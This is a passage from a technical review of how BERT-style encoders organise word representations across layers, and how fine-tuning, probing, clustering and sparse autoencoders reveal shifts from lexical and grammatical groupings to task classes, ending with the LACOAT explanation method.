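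Information about the input word decreased across the layers of the next-word model, and less sharply in the translation model. In the hidden-word model, it decreased at first, then rose in the top two layers. A test based on nearest neighbours gave a very similar curve. For each of 100 words, the researchers mixed 1,000 of its occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of similar words, such as "is" with "are", "was" and "were", and counted how many of the nearest neighbours were the same word. They report that the findings held for other datasets and random starting points.

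In ordinary text, the input word is also the word the model should predict, so these tests can't be used to distinguish retained information about the input from prediction. Voita and colleagues separated the two by testing tokens they had replaced at random. Information about the replacement fell with depth, while information about the original word rose. The top layers therefore seem to be building a prediction of the original word.

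Voita and colleagues infer that the recovered information comes from the surrounding words. It may also have been in the token's own vector all along, without affecting distances enough for K-means to detect it. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), which studies BERT itself, makes this plausible. BERT's vectors stay close to their layer 0 vectors up to layer 4, after which similarity alone identifies the input token less and less often, but the tokens remain largely identifiable throughout the model.

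The steady fall in similarity to layer 0 doesn't rule out a recovery at the top. Voita and colleagues compared vectors within a layer, and a word's occurrences can move closer together again even when they are far from where they started.

The evidence that BERT recovers lexical information is indirect. Ethayarajh's tests show small gains at layer 12, and Jawahar and colleagues' word-content score rises between layers 11 and 12. Voita and colleagues' result shows that training on hidden words can reverse the loss of lexical information, and there is no good reason to assume a steady decline in pre-trained BERT. Their models had half as many layers as BERT-base, however, so the result doesn't establish where in BERT a recovery would begin.

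The cluster profiles show no such reversal, since clusters that share letters or a WordNet category don't become more common again at layer 12. But a reversal could easily go undetected in these profiles. Because each word is limited to ten occurrences, a typical cluster must contain at least 21 different words even if each word's occurrences are tightly packed, so its label depends on which words are neighbours. If the top layers arrange words by the contexts they fit, the neighbours of "jug" needn't share its letters or its WordNet category.

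### Hidden and visible words

Whether the word is hidden also changes how well BERT's layers separate whole categories. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou, Le and colleagues, 2020) treats all of a category's vectors in a layer as one cloud, or manifold. It measures separability by manifold capacity, α = P/N, where P is the number of categories and N is the number of dimensions needed to separate them. To find N, one repeatedly assigns each category at random to one of two groups, and varies the number of dimensions until a flat boundary can separate the groups in about half of the trials. If 80 categories need 400 dimensions, the capacity is 0.2, and if they need only 200, it is 0.4. The paper mostly uses a theoretical formula that closely matched the results of this search.

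They took 50 occurrences for nearly every category from cased BERT-base and analysed each layer twice, once with the word visible and once with the mask symbol in its place.

| Categories | Trend with depth, word visible | Trend with depth, word hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 80 frequent words | Highest at layer 0, then falls steeply | Rises |
| 33 parts of speech | Falls less steeply | Rises |
| 61 semantic tags | Falls slightly | Rises |
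| Types of named entity | Mostly unchanged | Rises |
| Depth in the syntax tree | Mostly unchanged | Falls |

A masked word contributes only its position to its layer 0 vector, so BERT has to build up a prediction from context. A visible word is fully identified at layer 0, and context then makes the vectors of its occurrences more varied. Words can therefore become easier or harder to tell apart across the same layers, depending on whether they are masked. Clustering studies use visible words, although BERT's training relies mainly on masked ones.

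For visible words, capacity for parts of speech falls with depth, even though the cluster profiles show that clusters matching a part of speech become more common. One reason is that capacity treats all nouns as a single cloud of points, whereas clustering can divide them among many groups that each contain only nouns.

The results also depend on which words are tested. Categories with few members, such as determiners, are well separated at layer 0 and become more tangled in later layers, while nouns, verbs and other large categories start out tangled and change little. Dalvi and colleagues excluded most of the small categories, so their counts don't reflect this loss of separation. When Mamou and colleagues tested only 25 words with at least three possible parts of speech, such as "back", "cut" and "close", capacity rose with depth. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, which agrees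 with the probes and is fairly close to the cluster peak.

They also found that the amount of training data can reverse how a probe's accuracy changes across layers. A linear classifier trained on 80% of the examples identified parts of speech more accurately in later layers, as earlier probing work had found, but one trained on 10% became less accurate. They attribute this to later layers separating the different uses of each word while mixing the words themselves. Presumably, a probe with enough examples can learn the pattern for individual words, while one with few examples depends on the overall arrangement.

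The capacity for visible words can also rise when the training objective changes. After one update of fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, this capacity was 0.09, about twice the 0.04 expected from randomly shuffled labels. After 50 updates it was 0.24, and the model's F1 score had risen from 0.04 to 0.87.

### Dimensions and neighbourhoods in newer encoders

In their 2026 study of ModernBERT, BigBird and two text generators, Vallisa and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of vectors actually varies. A flat sheet in a room has intrinsic dimension 2, even though it takes three numbers to locate a point on it. The researchers count a token's neighbours within a certain radius (k_B) and within a fraction τ of that radius (k_A). The estimate is

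d = log(k_A / k_B) / log τ

with both counts averaged over all tokens of a word class. If halving the radius cuts the neighbours from 40 to 10, d is 2, and if it cuts them from 40 to 5, d is 3.

Dimension doesn't show which tokens are neighbours, so they also measured how much the neighbourhoods change between layers. For each token, they took the nearest neighbour in one layer and looked up that neighbour's rank in another layer, then divided the average rank by half the number of tokens. In a document of 1,000 tokens, an average rank of 50 gives 0.1. Values near 0 mean the neighbours stay the same, and values near 1 mean the two layers' neighbourhoods are unrelated.

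ModernBERT and BigBird did not follow the same sequence. In ModernBERT, the dimension of function words (determiners, pronouns and prepositions) levelled off in the middle layers before that of content words peaked. The dimension of determiners dropped sharply at layer 16, where their neighbours also changed abruptly. In BigBird, the dimension of determiners and pronouns fell over the first half of the network, and then the dimension of every class peaked at layer 13. These differences make it risky to apply layer numbers from BERT to newer encoders.

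In all four models, the word classes had more similar dimensions in the last layers. This is consistent with the many part-of-speech clusters in BERT's upper layers, because two groups can vary in the same number of directions and still be far apart.

Vallisa and colleagues also tested whether the vectors of function words, which have little meaning of their own, encode the topic of a document. They used 928 medical abstracts. A language model had sorted these into 15 specialties, and a clinician had checked the results. At each layer of the two encoders, they averaged the vectors of an abstract's content words and, separately, of its function words, and trained a classifier to predict the specialty from each average. Content-word vectors performed well from the earliest layers, since technical nouns indicate the topic. Function-word vectors performed much worse in the early layers, but almost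 as well as content-word vectors around layer 19 in both models.

Nobody had fine-tuned these encoders on medical specialties, so pre-training alone can bring information about a document's class into the representations of words like "the" and "of". But the test used a trained classifier, so it shows only that this information is present, not that it dominates. The result is therefore compatible with Durrani and colleagues' finding that pre-trained BERT has only neutral clusters on sentiment.

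In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measure the spread of whole layers. They stack the vectors of a text's tokens into a matrix Z, compute the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, and divide each by their sum to get shares pᵢ. The entropy of these shares, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is high when the vectors spread over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. Using natural logarithms, four equal shares give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17.

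BERT's entropy stays high across its layers, whereas the entropy of Pythia, a text generator, dips sharply in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to next-item prediction, because an image model with that objective shows it too. *CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast, found by estimating the matrix that best converts one layer's vectors into the next layer's. In RoBERTa this matrix keeps many directions at every depth, but in three text generators it keeps far fewer in the middle layers.

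High entropy doesn't show what the directions in a layer's representations stand for. The basis for BERT's clusters can change from shared letters to grammar and contextual meaning while the total spread hardly changes, so a flat entropy curve isn't evidence that all the layers do the same thing.

Skean and colleagues also tested every layer's vectors on 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and judging how similar two sentences are. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%. The best layer was often near the middle. The comparison somewhat favours intermediate layers because the best of many was chosen after seeing the scores, and this matters most for the smaller gains. The researchers suggest that the last layer can become too specialised in the pre-training objective. In BERT, the changes that make words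 easier to identify at layer 12 may also make that layer less useful for other tasks.

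## How fine-tuning makes clusters follow the task's classes

Pre-trained BERT's upper layers group words mostly by grammar and contextual meaning. Durrani and colleagues studied how fine-tuning changes these groups in three twelve-layer models: the cased version of BERT-base, the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa, and ALBERT, which uses one set of weights for all its layers. They fine-tuned each model separately on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film-review sentences, separating toxic from non-toxic sentences (hate-speech detection), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (natural language inference).

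The researchers ran each task's training sentences through the pre-trained and fine-tuned versions of a model, then used Ward's method to form 600 clusters in each layer. They set the alignment threshold at 95% and counted only clusters with more than five different words. The patterns were much the same with 1,000 clusters and with higher or lower thresholds.

### How many clusters survive fine-tuning

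Durrani and colleagues first compared the clusters in the pre-trained and fine-tuned models. One cluster matches another if at least 95% of its words also belong to the other. On the sentiment task, many clusters matched in the lower layers, fewer further up, and almost none at the top. In XLM-RoBERTa, some clusters from the higher layers of the pre-trained model reappeared in lower layers of the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning had moved them down instead of breaking them up.

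After fine-tuning, ALBERT's clusters matched those of the pre-trained model only in the first two or three layers. BERT can adapt its top layers and leave the bottom ones nearly unchanged, but ALBERT's layers share weights, so any change affects all of them.

Even at layer 0, only 52% of BERT's clusters matched, compared with 46% of XLM-RoBERTa's and 38% of ALBERT's. Durrani and colleagues conclude that every layer changes substantially, but their measure may exaggerate the change. Two 100-word clusters that share 94 words count as a mismatch. Ward's method also never undoes a merger, so a slight change in the vectors can move whole groups of words to different clusters. Adding a little noise to the pre-trained model's vectors and clustering them again would show how many matches to expect when almost nothing has changed.

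### What happens to the grammatical clusters

The researchers also compared the clusters with automatically assigned linguistic tags. The table shows the percentage of clusters, across all layers, that matched a tag before and after fine-tuning on sentiment.

| Type of tag | BERT before | BERT after | XLM-RoBERTa before | XLM-RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 17.6 | 11.2 | 20.6 | 15.1 |
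| Semantic tag | 23.5 | 17.0 | 22.6 | 18.0 |
| Phrase tag | 27.3 | 21.4 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| CCG category | 20.6 | 15.1 | 17.9 | 15.2 |

These averages understate the change in the top layers. The lower and middle layers of the sentiment model kept their part-of-speech clusters, but in BERT's final layers the share of such clusters fell below 5%. ALBERT lost far more overall. The share of its clusters that matched semantic tags fell from 27.3% to 5.3%, and part-of-speech clusters remained only in its first two layers.

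Durrani and colleagues suggest that a word's part of speech matters for predicting a masked word but isn't critical for judging sentiment. As a control, they used the tagging model described earlier. In pre-trained BERT, at most 23% of the clusters in any layer matched a part of speech, compared with close to 84% in the tagging model, whose top six layers had reorganised around the tags.

Yu and colleagues found similar results for the last layer of their own tagging models. With a 90% threshold, 87% of clusters matched a tag in BERT, 83% in RoBERTa and 86% in XLM-RoBERTa. Some of the remaining clusters combined closely related words with different tags, such as "Sweden" and "Swedish". So some clusters still group words by meaning, even after a model is trained to separate parts of speech.

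### Positive, negative and toxic clusters

In the fine-tuned sentiment models, many clusters in the last layers align with the positive or negative class. Negative clusters dominate the last two layers of BERT, while ALBERT has more positive ones. Class-aligned clusters appear much earlier in ALBERT, from layer 3 onwards, which is about where its clusters stop matching those of the pre-trained version.

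Durrani and colleagues tested whether an excess of negative clusters meant that a model was biased towards negative predictions. They ran the models on about 37,000 random sentences, and BERT labelled 69.5% of them negative, XLM-RoBERTa 67.4% and ALBERT 64.4%. This ranking weakly supports the idea, but ALBERT favoured negative predictions despite having more positive clusters, and the researchers found no clear evidence of a link.

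Ward's method tends to divide a widely spread set of vectors into more clusters than a compact set of the same size. An excess of negative clusters may therefore mean only that the vectors for words in negative sentences are more spread out.

The hate-speech models showed the same pattern as the sentiment models, with toxic and non-toxic clusters in the upper layers. One toxic cluster at layer 10 of BERT consists of racial slurs. This cluster is class-aligned, but it could also be described as lexical because its members have related dictionary meanings. Class and word meaning can thus coincide when a task's labels depend heavily on particular words. The meaning of a neutral word such as "film" doesn't indicate the class, so its occurrences can follow the class only if the model places them according to the rest of the sentence.

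### Class-aligned clusters layer by layer

Yu and colleagues give exact counts for every layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa after fine-tuning on film-review sentiment. They formed 400 clusters per layer and used a 90% threshold. Their sample contained up to 20 occurrences of each word and the [CLS] vector of every training example. Each [CLS] vector was given its example's label.

They also identified the most salient token in each training example, the one with the highest attribution score for the prediction, and measured the percentage of these tokens that were in a cluster aligned with the class the model predicted. A token in a mixed cluster counts as a miss. In the table, "salient" is this percentage, and "aligned" is the number of positive and negative clusters out of 400.

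| Layer | BERT, aligned | BERT, salient | RoBERTa, aligned | RoBERTa, salient | XLM-RoBERTa, aligned | XLM-RoBERTa, salient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 6.40 | 45 | 12.08 | 55 | 7.46 |
| 1 | 54 | 7.12 | 50 | 12.46 | 58 | 5.57 |
| 2 | 52 | 7.66 | 49 | 17.29 | 62 | 6.36 |
| 3 | 53 | 7.13 | 60 | 22.00 | 62 | 8.03 |
| 4 | 57 | 12.18 | 52 | 20.08 | 69 | 9.71 |
| 5 | 56 | 13.24 | 51 | 24.25 | 68 | 8.88 |
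| 6 | 57 | 11.18 | 46 | 17.26 | 60 | 8.75 |
| 7 | 51 | 12.80 | 58 | 39.87 | 68 | 14.05 |
| 8 | 49 | 4.06 | 141 | 92.84 | 71 | 15.75 |
| 9 | 70 | 31.94 | 352 | 99.59 | 89 | 32.63 |
| 10 | 156 | 99.57 | 375 | 99.69 | 349 | 92.06 |
| 11 | 223 | 99.71 | 378 | 99.48 | 366 | 94.97 |
| 12 | 311 | 99.25 | 380 | 99.27 | 375 | 99.08 |

By layer 12, 78% of BERT's clusters, 95% of RoBERTa's and 94% of XLM-RoBERTa's are class-aligned. A model with a larger share of class-aligned clusters isn't always more accurate on the task. BERT's accuracy was 94.5% and XLM-RoBERTa's was 93.8%.

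The lowest layers provide a rough baseline. At layer 0, vectors don't depend on the neighbouring words, yet 50 of BERT's 400 clusters are already class-aligned, 49 of them with the negative class. This may be because the sample contains more words from negative reviews, or because some words occur mainly in negative reviews. The share of class-aligned clusters stays at around 12% to 14% up to layer 8, so the change to explain is the rise from about 13% to 78%.

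After layer 8, the number of class-aligned clusters in BERT rises fairly steadily, from 49 to 70, 156, 223 and 311. The match for the most salient token instead jumps from 31.94% at layer 9 to 99.57% at layer 10, where 61% of the clusters are still mixed. Most clusters therefore don't switch to following the class between these two layers, even though the most salient tokens do.

[CLS] probably accounts for much of the jump. It is the most salient token at layer 12 because the output layer uses only its vector. If it is already the most salient token in most examples at layer 10, and its vectors form pure positive and negative clusters there, the match will be almost perfect regardless of how the vectors for ordinary words cluster. Yu and colleagues don't report how often [CLS] is the most salient token at each layer, or how many of the class-aligned clusters consist of [CLS] vectors. Separate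 counts for ordinary words would show how much fine-tuning changes their representations too.

The change occurs at different layers in different models. In RoBERTa, the match for the most salient token rises from 39.87% at layer 7 to 92.84% at layer 8, and most clusters become class-aligned one layer later. In XLM-RoBERTa, both measures jump between layers 9 and 10.

The XLM-RoBERTa results also support the point about spread. Layer 11 has 256 negative clusters and 110 positive ones, but layer 12 has 105 negative and 270 positive. The sentences and their labels are the same at both layers, so the balance between positive and negative clusters can't be a simple measure of the model's bias.

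The task matters as well. On toxicity, with 600 clusters per layer, the number of class-aligned clusters in BERT grows from 95 at layer 9 to 189 at layer 10, 408 at layer 11 and 529 (88%) at layer 12. But the match for the most salient token is already 84.41% at layer 9, and it varies erratically in earlier layers, from about 50% at layers 3 and 4 to 11.30% at layer 5 and 66.21% at layer 6. A few large clusters that fall just above the threshold in one layer and just below it in the next could produce such swings. The jump between layers 9 and 10 that BERT shows on one sentiment dataset therefore does not mark a fixed boundary in the model.

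In BERT's tagging model, the match rises earlier and more gradually. At a 95% threshold, it goes from 23.81% at layer 4 to 64.83% at layer 6, 86.96% at layer 8 and 92.16% at layer 12. This makes sense because pre-trained BERT already has many part-of-speech clusters in its middle layers, which gives fine-tuning a grouping to build on, whereas it has no such grouping for sentiment.

### The inference exception

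On natural language inference, Durrani and colleagues found no class-aligned word clusters in any of the three models. The upper layers still lost many of their grammatical clusters, as they did on the other tasks. So fine-tuning doesn't always replace grammatical clusters with class-aligned ones, and the task labels don't show what the new clusters have in common.

The likely reason is that single words reveal little about how two sentences are related. The same first sentence can also appear in several pairs with different labels. Durrani and colleagues add that a better alignment rule might need to consider both sentences together, and that clusters of single words could miss important phrases.

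Yu and colleagues' results complicate this account. At layer 12, 82% of RoBERTa's clusters and 58% of XLM-RoBERTa's were aligned with one of the three inference labels, but none of BERT's were. In the lower layers of all three models, at most 7 of the 400 clusters were aligned, so the proportions of the labels in the data can't explain the high percentages at layer 12.

Both studies tested XLM-RoBERTa on inference, but the first found no class-aligned clusters, while the second found that more than half of its clusters were class-aligned. The most likely reason is that the second study included [CLS] vectors, where the model has to combine information about the two sentences. The second study also used a lower threshold and fewer clusters. Its results show that inference isn't too complex for class-aligned clusters to form, but they don't contradict the claim that ordinary words carry little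 information about the label.

BERT's zero is harder to explain. Yu and colleagues suggest that the task may be too complex for BERT to capture, but their BERT model reached 84.0% accuracy on inference, close to XLM-RoBERTa's 84.5%. The output layer calculates its scores from the layer 12 [CLS] vector, so that vector must contain the information needed for most of the correct answers. Perhaps BERT's [CLS] vectors contain the class but other information has more effect on the distances between them, or perhaps there was an error in the analysis of BERT. Clustering the [CLS] vectors separately would help to decide between these explanations.

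### Is the grammatical information lost?

The evidence from Durrani and colleagues shows that linguistic knowledge no longer determines the clusters in the higher layers. They write that this knowledge largely vanishes from those layers, but information can remain when another property outweighs it, as in the earlier example with two directions.

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues tested this with probes in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020). They fine-tuned uncased BERT-base on inference, answering questions about a passage, and dependency parsing, which finds the grammatical links between words. They then trained edge probes like those of Tenney and colleagues on the fine-tuned models. The table gives the F1 score for pre-trained BERT, then the change in points for layer 0 alone and for each fine-tuned model.

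| What the probe must predict | Pre-trained BERT | Layer 0 alone | Fine-tuned on inference | Fine-tuned on questions | Fine-tuned on parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −8.99 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 |
| Phrase type | 84.35 | −24.13 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
| Grammatical links | 95.45 | −15.57 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 |
| Semantic roles | 92.87 | −13.57 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 |
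| Coreference | 95.72 | −5.82 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 |
| Relations between entities | 79.50 | −20.68 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 |

Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't make BERT forget what it learned about language. They describe the changes as comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, which was about 0.7 points. Many of the changes are that small, but several are three or four times as large, so some information probably becomes harder to extract. Even these losses are small compared with the drop from the full model to layer 0.

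The edge-probing scores aren't broken down by layer, and the disagreement is about the top layers. For those, the researchers used a structural probe, which learns a matrix B and predicts how many links separate two words in the syntax tree. For words i and j with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, its prediction is

(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

This is the squared distance between the two vectors after B transforms them. B can stretch the directions that encode syntax and shrink the others, so the probe can find a tree even if syntax has little influence on ordinary distances. The probe's accuracy fell slightly after fine-tuning on inference and on questions, mainly at the last layer. Fine-tuning on parsing improved it from as early as layer 5.

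Both groups tested BERT on inference, though in different versions. Grammatical clusters declined in the upper layers, yet the part-of-speech probe lost only 0.17 points. This suggests that fine-tuning removes little grammatical information and mostly makes other information outweigh it. The evidence is less direct for sentiment, which Merchant and colleagues didn't test. Durrani and colleagues also mention their own 2021 work, which found that linguistic knowledge declined in the final layers of fine-tuned models, so the amount lost may well depend on the task.

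### How fine-tuning separates the classes

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, studied how fine-tuning moves the vectors. They used DirectProbe, which groups the vectors into clusters so that each cluster contains only one label and the clusters' convex hulls don't overlap. (A convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all of a cluster's points.) If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can separate the labels. Extra clusters mean the vectors of some label are scattered among those of others.

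They applied this to uncased BERT models of five sizes and to five tasks. One task was to sort questions into 50 types using the [CLS] vector. In the last layer of pre-trained BERT-base, DirectProbe needed 162 clusters for the 50 types. After fine-tuning, it needed 51, and the accuracy of a newly trained probe rose from 85.2% to 90.4%.

Fine-tuning can greatly rearrange a model's vectors without adding much information to them. In the smallest model, which has two layers, fine-tuning on parts of speech cut the number of clusters from 3,936 to 20, but the probe's accuracy rose only from 90.8% to 91.7%. Almost all of the information was there before fine-tuning, but extracting it required a more complex classifier.

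In BERT-base, by contrast, the last layer already had a single cluster for each label on the other four tasks, which covered parts of speech, grammatical links and two ways of classifying prepositions. Fine-tuning moved these clusters further apart instead of combining scattered groups. Zhou and Srikumar found that the distance from each label's cluster to the nearest other cluster increased in the last layer. The clusters moved in different directions and by different amounts, so fine-tuning didn't simply scale up the whole layer, which would have left Ward's clusters unchanged.

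This is direct evidence that fine-tuning can make information that is already present dominant. Separability alone is a fairly weak test, however, because flat boundaries can easily separate a limited number of points in 768 dimensions. All four tasks also concern grammar or the use of function words, which BERT is likely to learn in pre-training. The results don't show whether the same holds for sentiment.

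### How far down the changes reach

Merchant and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to locate the changes without relying on a particular label. They took 5,000 tokens, calculated the cosine similarity of every pair in both the pre-trained and fine-tuned models, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation near 1 means that tokens that were similar before fine-tuning are still similar after it.

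Which layers fine-tuning changes depends on the task, but BERT's lower layers usually change little. For inference and question answering, the fine-tuned models differed from the pre-trained one mainly in the top layers, while the parsing model began to diverge around layer 5. Merchant and colleagues checked these results by freezing some layers during fine-tuning, and the results agreed with the similarity analysis. Zhou and Srikumar found that even in the higher layers, the label clusters largely kept their positions relative to one another.

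This seems to conflict with the cluster comparison, in which 48% of BERT's layer 0 clusters no longer matched. The results can differ because a small movement of the vectors changes the similarity scores only slightly but can make a cluster fail a strict matching rule. The cluster comparison is therefore weaker evidence of large changes in the lowest layers.

### Training sentences and new sentences

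Durrani et al. and Yu et al. clustered sentences from the tasks' training data. The model was fine-tuned on these sentences and their labels, so class-aligned clusters may be purer than they would be on new text.

Zhou and Srikumar found signs of such a difference. For each pair of labels, they measured the distance between the two clusters in the training data and again in the test data, then correlated the two sets of distances. Fine-tuning a four-layer BERT on parts of speech lowered the correlation from 0.96 to 0.72. On one of the preposition tasks, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.44, and the probe's test accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.1%, the only case in which fine-tuning reduced accuracy. In most cases, accuracy improved even though the arrangement of the labels became less similar between the two datasets.

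Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning greatly changed the representations of sentences like those in the task but left the representations of other sentences close to the pre-trained model's. The 78% figure for BERT's last layer therefore applies to film reviews that the model was trained on. The share would probably be somewhat lower for new reviews, and it could be much lower for news articles.

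### Sparse autoencoders on fine-tuned BERT

Probes test for properties a researcher chooses in advance, and clustering assigns each vector to a single group. A sparse autoencoder avoids both restrictions. It is a small network that converts a vector into a longer list of numbers, most close to zero, and then reconstructs the vector from that list. Researchers hope each number, called a feature, will correspond to one recognisable property. Several features can be active for the same word.

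In *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, Nadipalli (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with 1,024 features on layers 3, 6 and 12 of uncased BERT-base, before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning tasks were predicting the sentiment of film reviews, the star ratings of Spotify app reviews, and the topics of news headlines. Autoencoder training minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty λΣ|hᵢ| that pushes unneeded features towards zero, where hᵢ is the value of feature i and λ is 0.001. For each layer, Nadipalli chose the three features whose values varied most and inspected their activity on test sentences.

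At layer 12 of the fine-tuned film-review model, a feature was strongly active on a sentence about a predictable plot and terrible acting, but not on a similar sentence praising the film. The pre-trained model's features barely distinguished the two sentences. In the news model, a layer 12 feature was active on "recipes" and "healthy", which fit the food category.

Layer 6 had a less obvious pattern. After fine-tuning on film reviews, its features were more active on negative words, but on some test sentences they were active mainly on [CLS], punctuation and the end-of-sentence token.

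The results for layer 3 don't fit the claim in the study's abstract that early layers mainly retain general representations. In the film-review analysis, the features chosen for the pre-trained model were active on words like articles and prepositions. After fine-tuning, the chosen features were active on "cast", "plot" and "director", and their values varied with sentiment. If this is right, task-related information reaches layer 3 well before it dominates any clusters. That would be compatible with the counts of Yu and colleagues, which show no increase in class-aligned clusters below layer 9.

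But the evidence is weak. Nadipalli trained a separate autoencoder for each model, so the three most variable features before fine-tuning may not correspond to the three after it. An apparent change in what a layer encodes may be a change in which features varied most. Three features out of 1,024 are also too few to show much about the whole layer, and Nadipalli gives example sentences but doesn't report how often the patterns held.

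Nadipalli also measured the cosine similarity between average vectors before and after fine-tuning. It was close to 1 in the first layers and fell most sharply beyond layer 10, and the news task caused the largest drop. This fits the other evidence that fine-tuning mainly changes the top layers. But averaging many vectors removes most of the differences between words, so a similarity near 1 doesn't rule out the changes at layer 3.

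### Similar effects without task fine-tuning

Class-aligned clusters can also form without fine-tuning on the task. Yu and colleagues prompted the chat version of Llama-2-7B, a text generator, to classify film reviews, and clustered the vector of the last token in each prompt. Of 400 clusters, 30 were class-aligned at layer 4, 244 at layer 16 and 267 (67%) at layer 32. The model had been trained to follow instructions, but not on these labels, so the instruction in the prompt was apparently enough to make many of the vectors cluster by class.

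Such counts can be misleading. At layer 0, 399 of the 400 clusters were class-aligned, although the model had not yet processed any context. If every prompt ended with the same token, all the layer 0 vectors would be identical, and the algorithm could form 400 clusters only by splitting them arbitrarily. The result would probably be one huge mixed cluster and 399 tiny ones, and any cluster with only one member counts as class-aligned because it contains only one label.

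Training that involves no classes can also make the last layer the most useful one for meaning. Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, took models already trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings and fine-tuned them on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms or of terms and definitions. For each layer from 5 to 12, they tested how highly a model ranked the correct paraphrase of a noun phrase among many candidates. Layer 12 was by far the best even before this fine-tuning, which increased its lead. Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers usually did better, but most sentence encoders are trained by comparing vectors computed from their last layer, which directly improves that layer.

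In the main model, fine-tuning lowered anisotropy from 0.126 to 0.012, so the vectors pointed in more varied directions. The effective rank, which estimates how many directions the vectors use, hardly changed, from 247.0 to 247.2. Mohr and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rearranges the space without expanding it. Zhou and Srikumar similarly found that fine-tuning moves existing label clusters apart.

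After this rearrangement, the correct definition of a term appeared among the top ten candidates 65.4% of the time, up from 55.2% before fine-tuning. But for paraphrases of noun phrases, the same measure fell from 70.4% to 65.6%. It fell most for phrases like "electric car", in which the adjective stands for an unstated relation (a car powered by electricity). Training on synonyms and definitions does little to teach such relations.

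These results come from a single training run per condition. The models had also had earlier sentence training, so they are closer to a BERT that has already been fine-tuned once than to pre-trained BERT. The researchers caution that a model without that earlier training may behave differently.

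## How the choice of layer changes an explanation

Suppose a fine-tuned model classifies a film review as negative and a user wants to know why. One common kind of explanation highlights the words that contributed most to the prediction. If it highlights "flat", the user still can't tell whether the model represented the word as a description of a surface or as a criticism of the jokes. Looking at which words have similar representations in a layer can help distinguish the two. But these words differ between layers, even for the same occurrence of "flat", so the explanation depends on which layer the researcher picks.

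### LACOAT's four steps

Yu and colleagues built their explanation method, LACOAT (Latent Concept Attribution), on the class-aligned clusters they had counted in each layer. It explains one prediction at a time and can do so from any layer.

Researchers first cluster the layer's vectors for the task's training data, using Ward's method. They only need to do this once per layer. The sentiment task has 13,878 training examples, and the sample leaves out words that occur fewer than five times. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, the clusters were sparse and incoherent.

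The second step finds the salient tokens in the new input with integrated gradients, an attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017. Let h be all the numbers in the layer's vectors for this input, and let F(h) be the score that the rest of the model then gives to the predicted class. The method compares h with a baseline h′, which in LACOAT consists entirely of zeros. The attribution of the number hᵢ is

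IGᵢ = (hᵢ − h′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(h′ + a(h − h′))/∂hᵢ da

The derivative measures how much F changes when hᵢ changes slightly. As a goes from 0 to 1, the vectors move in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values, and the integral averages the derivative along the way. Yu and colleagues approximate the integral with 500 steps. A token's score is the sum of the attributions of its 768 numbers.

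As an invented example, suppose "not" and "bad" are represented by the numbers 2 and 3, and F is their product. At a fraction a of the way from zero to these values, the derivative of F is 3a for "not" and 2a for "bad". These derivatives average 1.5 and 1 along the path, so "not" gets 2 × 1.5 = 3 and "bad" gets 3 × 1 = 3. The scores add up to 6, which is the difference between F and its baseline value. Using only the derivatives at the actual input would give each word 6, for a total of 12, double the actual difference.

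LACOAT selects the highest-scoring tokens until they make up at least half of the total attribution. If the top three tokens have shares of 30%, 25% and 15%, it selects the first two.

The third step assigns each of these tokens to a cluster. The new input wasn't part of the clustering, so the researchers train a logistic regression classifier on the training vectors, with the cluster numbers as labels. For 400 clusters, the classifier has 400 × 768 = 307,200 weights.

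In the last step, ChatGPT receives the input sentence and words or sentences from the cluster, and describes the most prominent relation between them. The prompt leaves out the model's prediction. When the prompt included it, ChatGPT produced an explanation that fitted the predicted label even when the label was wrong.

### One review at three layers

The best-known LACOAT example, the negative review mentioned near the start, uses RoBERTa. Its layer 0 cluster contains comparatives and superlatives of both polarities, so a user learns only what sort of word was most salient, which would be equally true in a positive review. The layer 6 cluster of negative adjectives and adverbs is more informative because it suggests that the model has taken the word as criticism. At layer 12, [CLS] is the most salient token, and the explanation consists of five sentences from its cluster.

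A second example shows the same pattern. Its layer 0 cluster contains forms of the verb "sit" and has little to do with how the review uses the word. Most words in its layer 6 cluster match the review's sentiment, and its layer 12 cluster again contains whole sentences.

The middle step is probably less typical than these examples suggest. At layer 6 of this model, 45 of the 400 clusters were negative and one was positive. Only 17% of the most salient tokens were in a cluster that matched the predicted class. That measure is strict, because a cluster of critical words doesn't count as a match if too many of them come from favourable reviews, as in "never dull". Even so, layer 6 wouldn't give such a clear explanation for most reviews, and would hardly ever give one for favourable reviews.

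Yu and colleagues conclude that the last layer's clusters are the most informative and best fit the input and its prediction. They use only that layer in much of their later analysis. The most obvious drawback of this choice is that it loses lexical information.

### What layer 12 leaves out

A sentence classifier's output layer uses only the [CLS] vector, so at layer 12 the derivative of F with respect to every other token's vector is zero. [CLS] therefore receives all of the attribution for every review, and layer 11 is the last layer at which a word can receive any.

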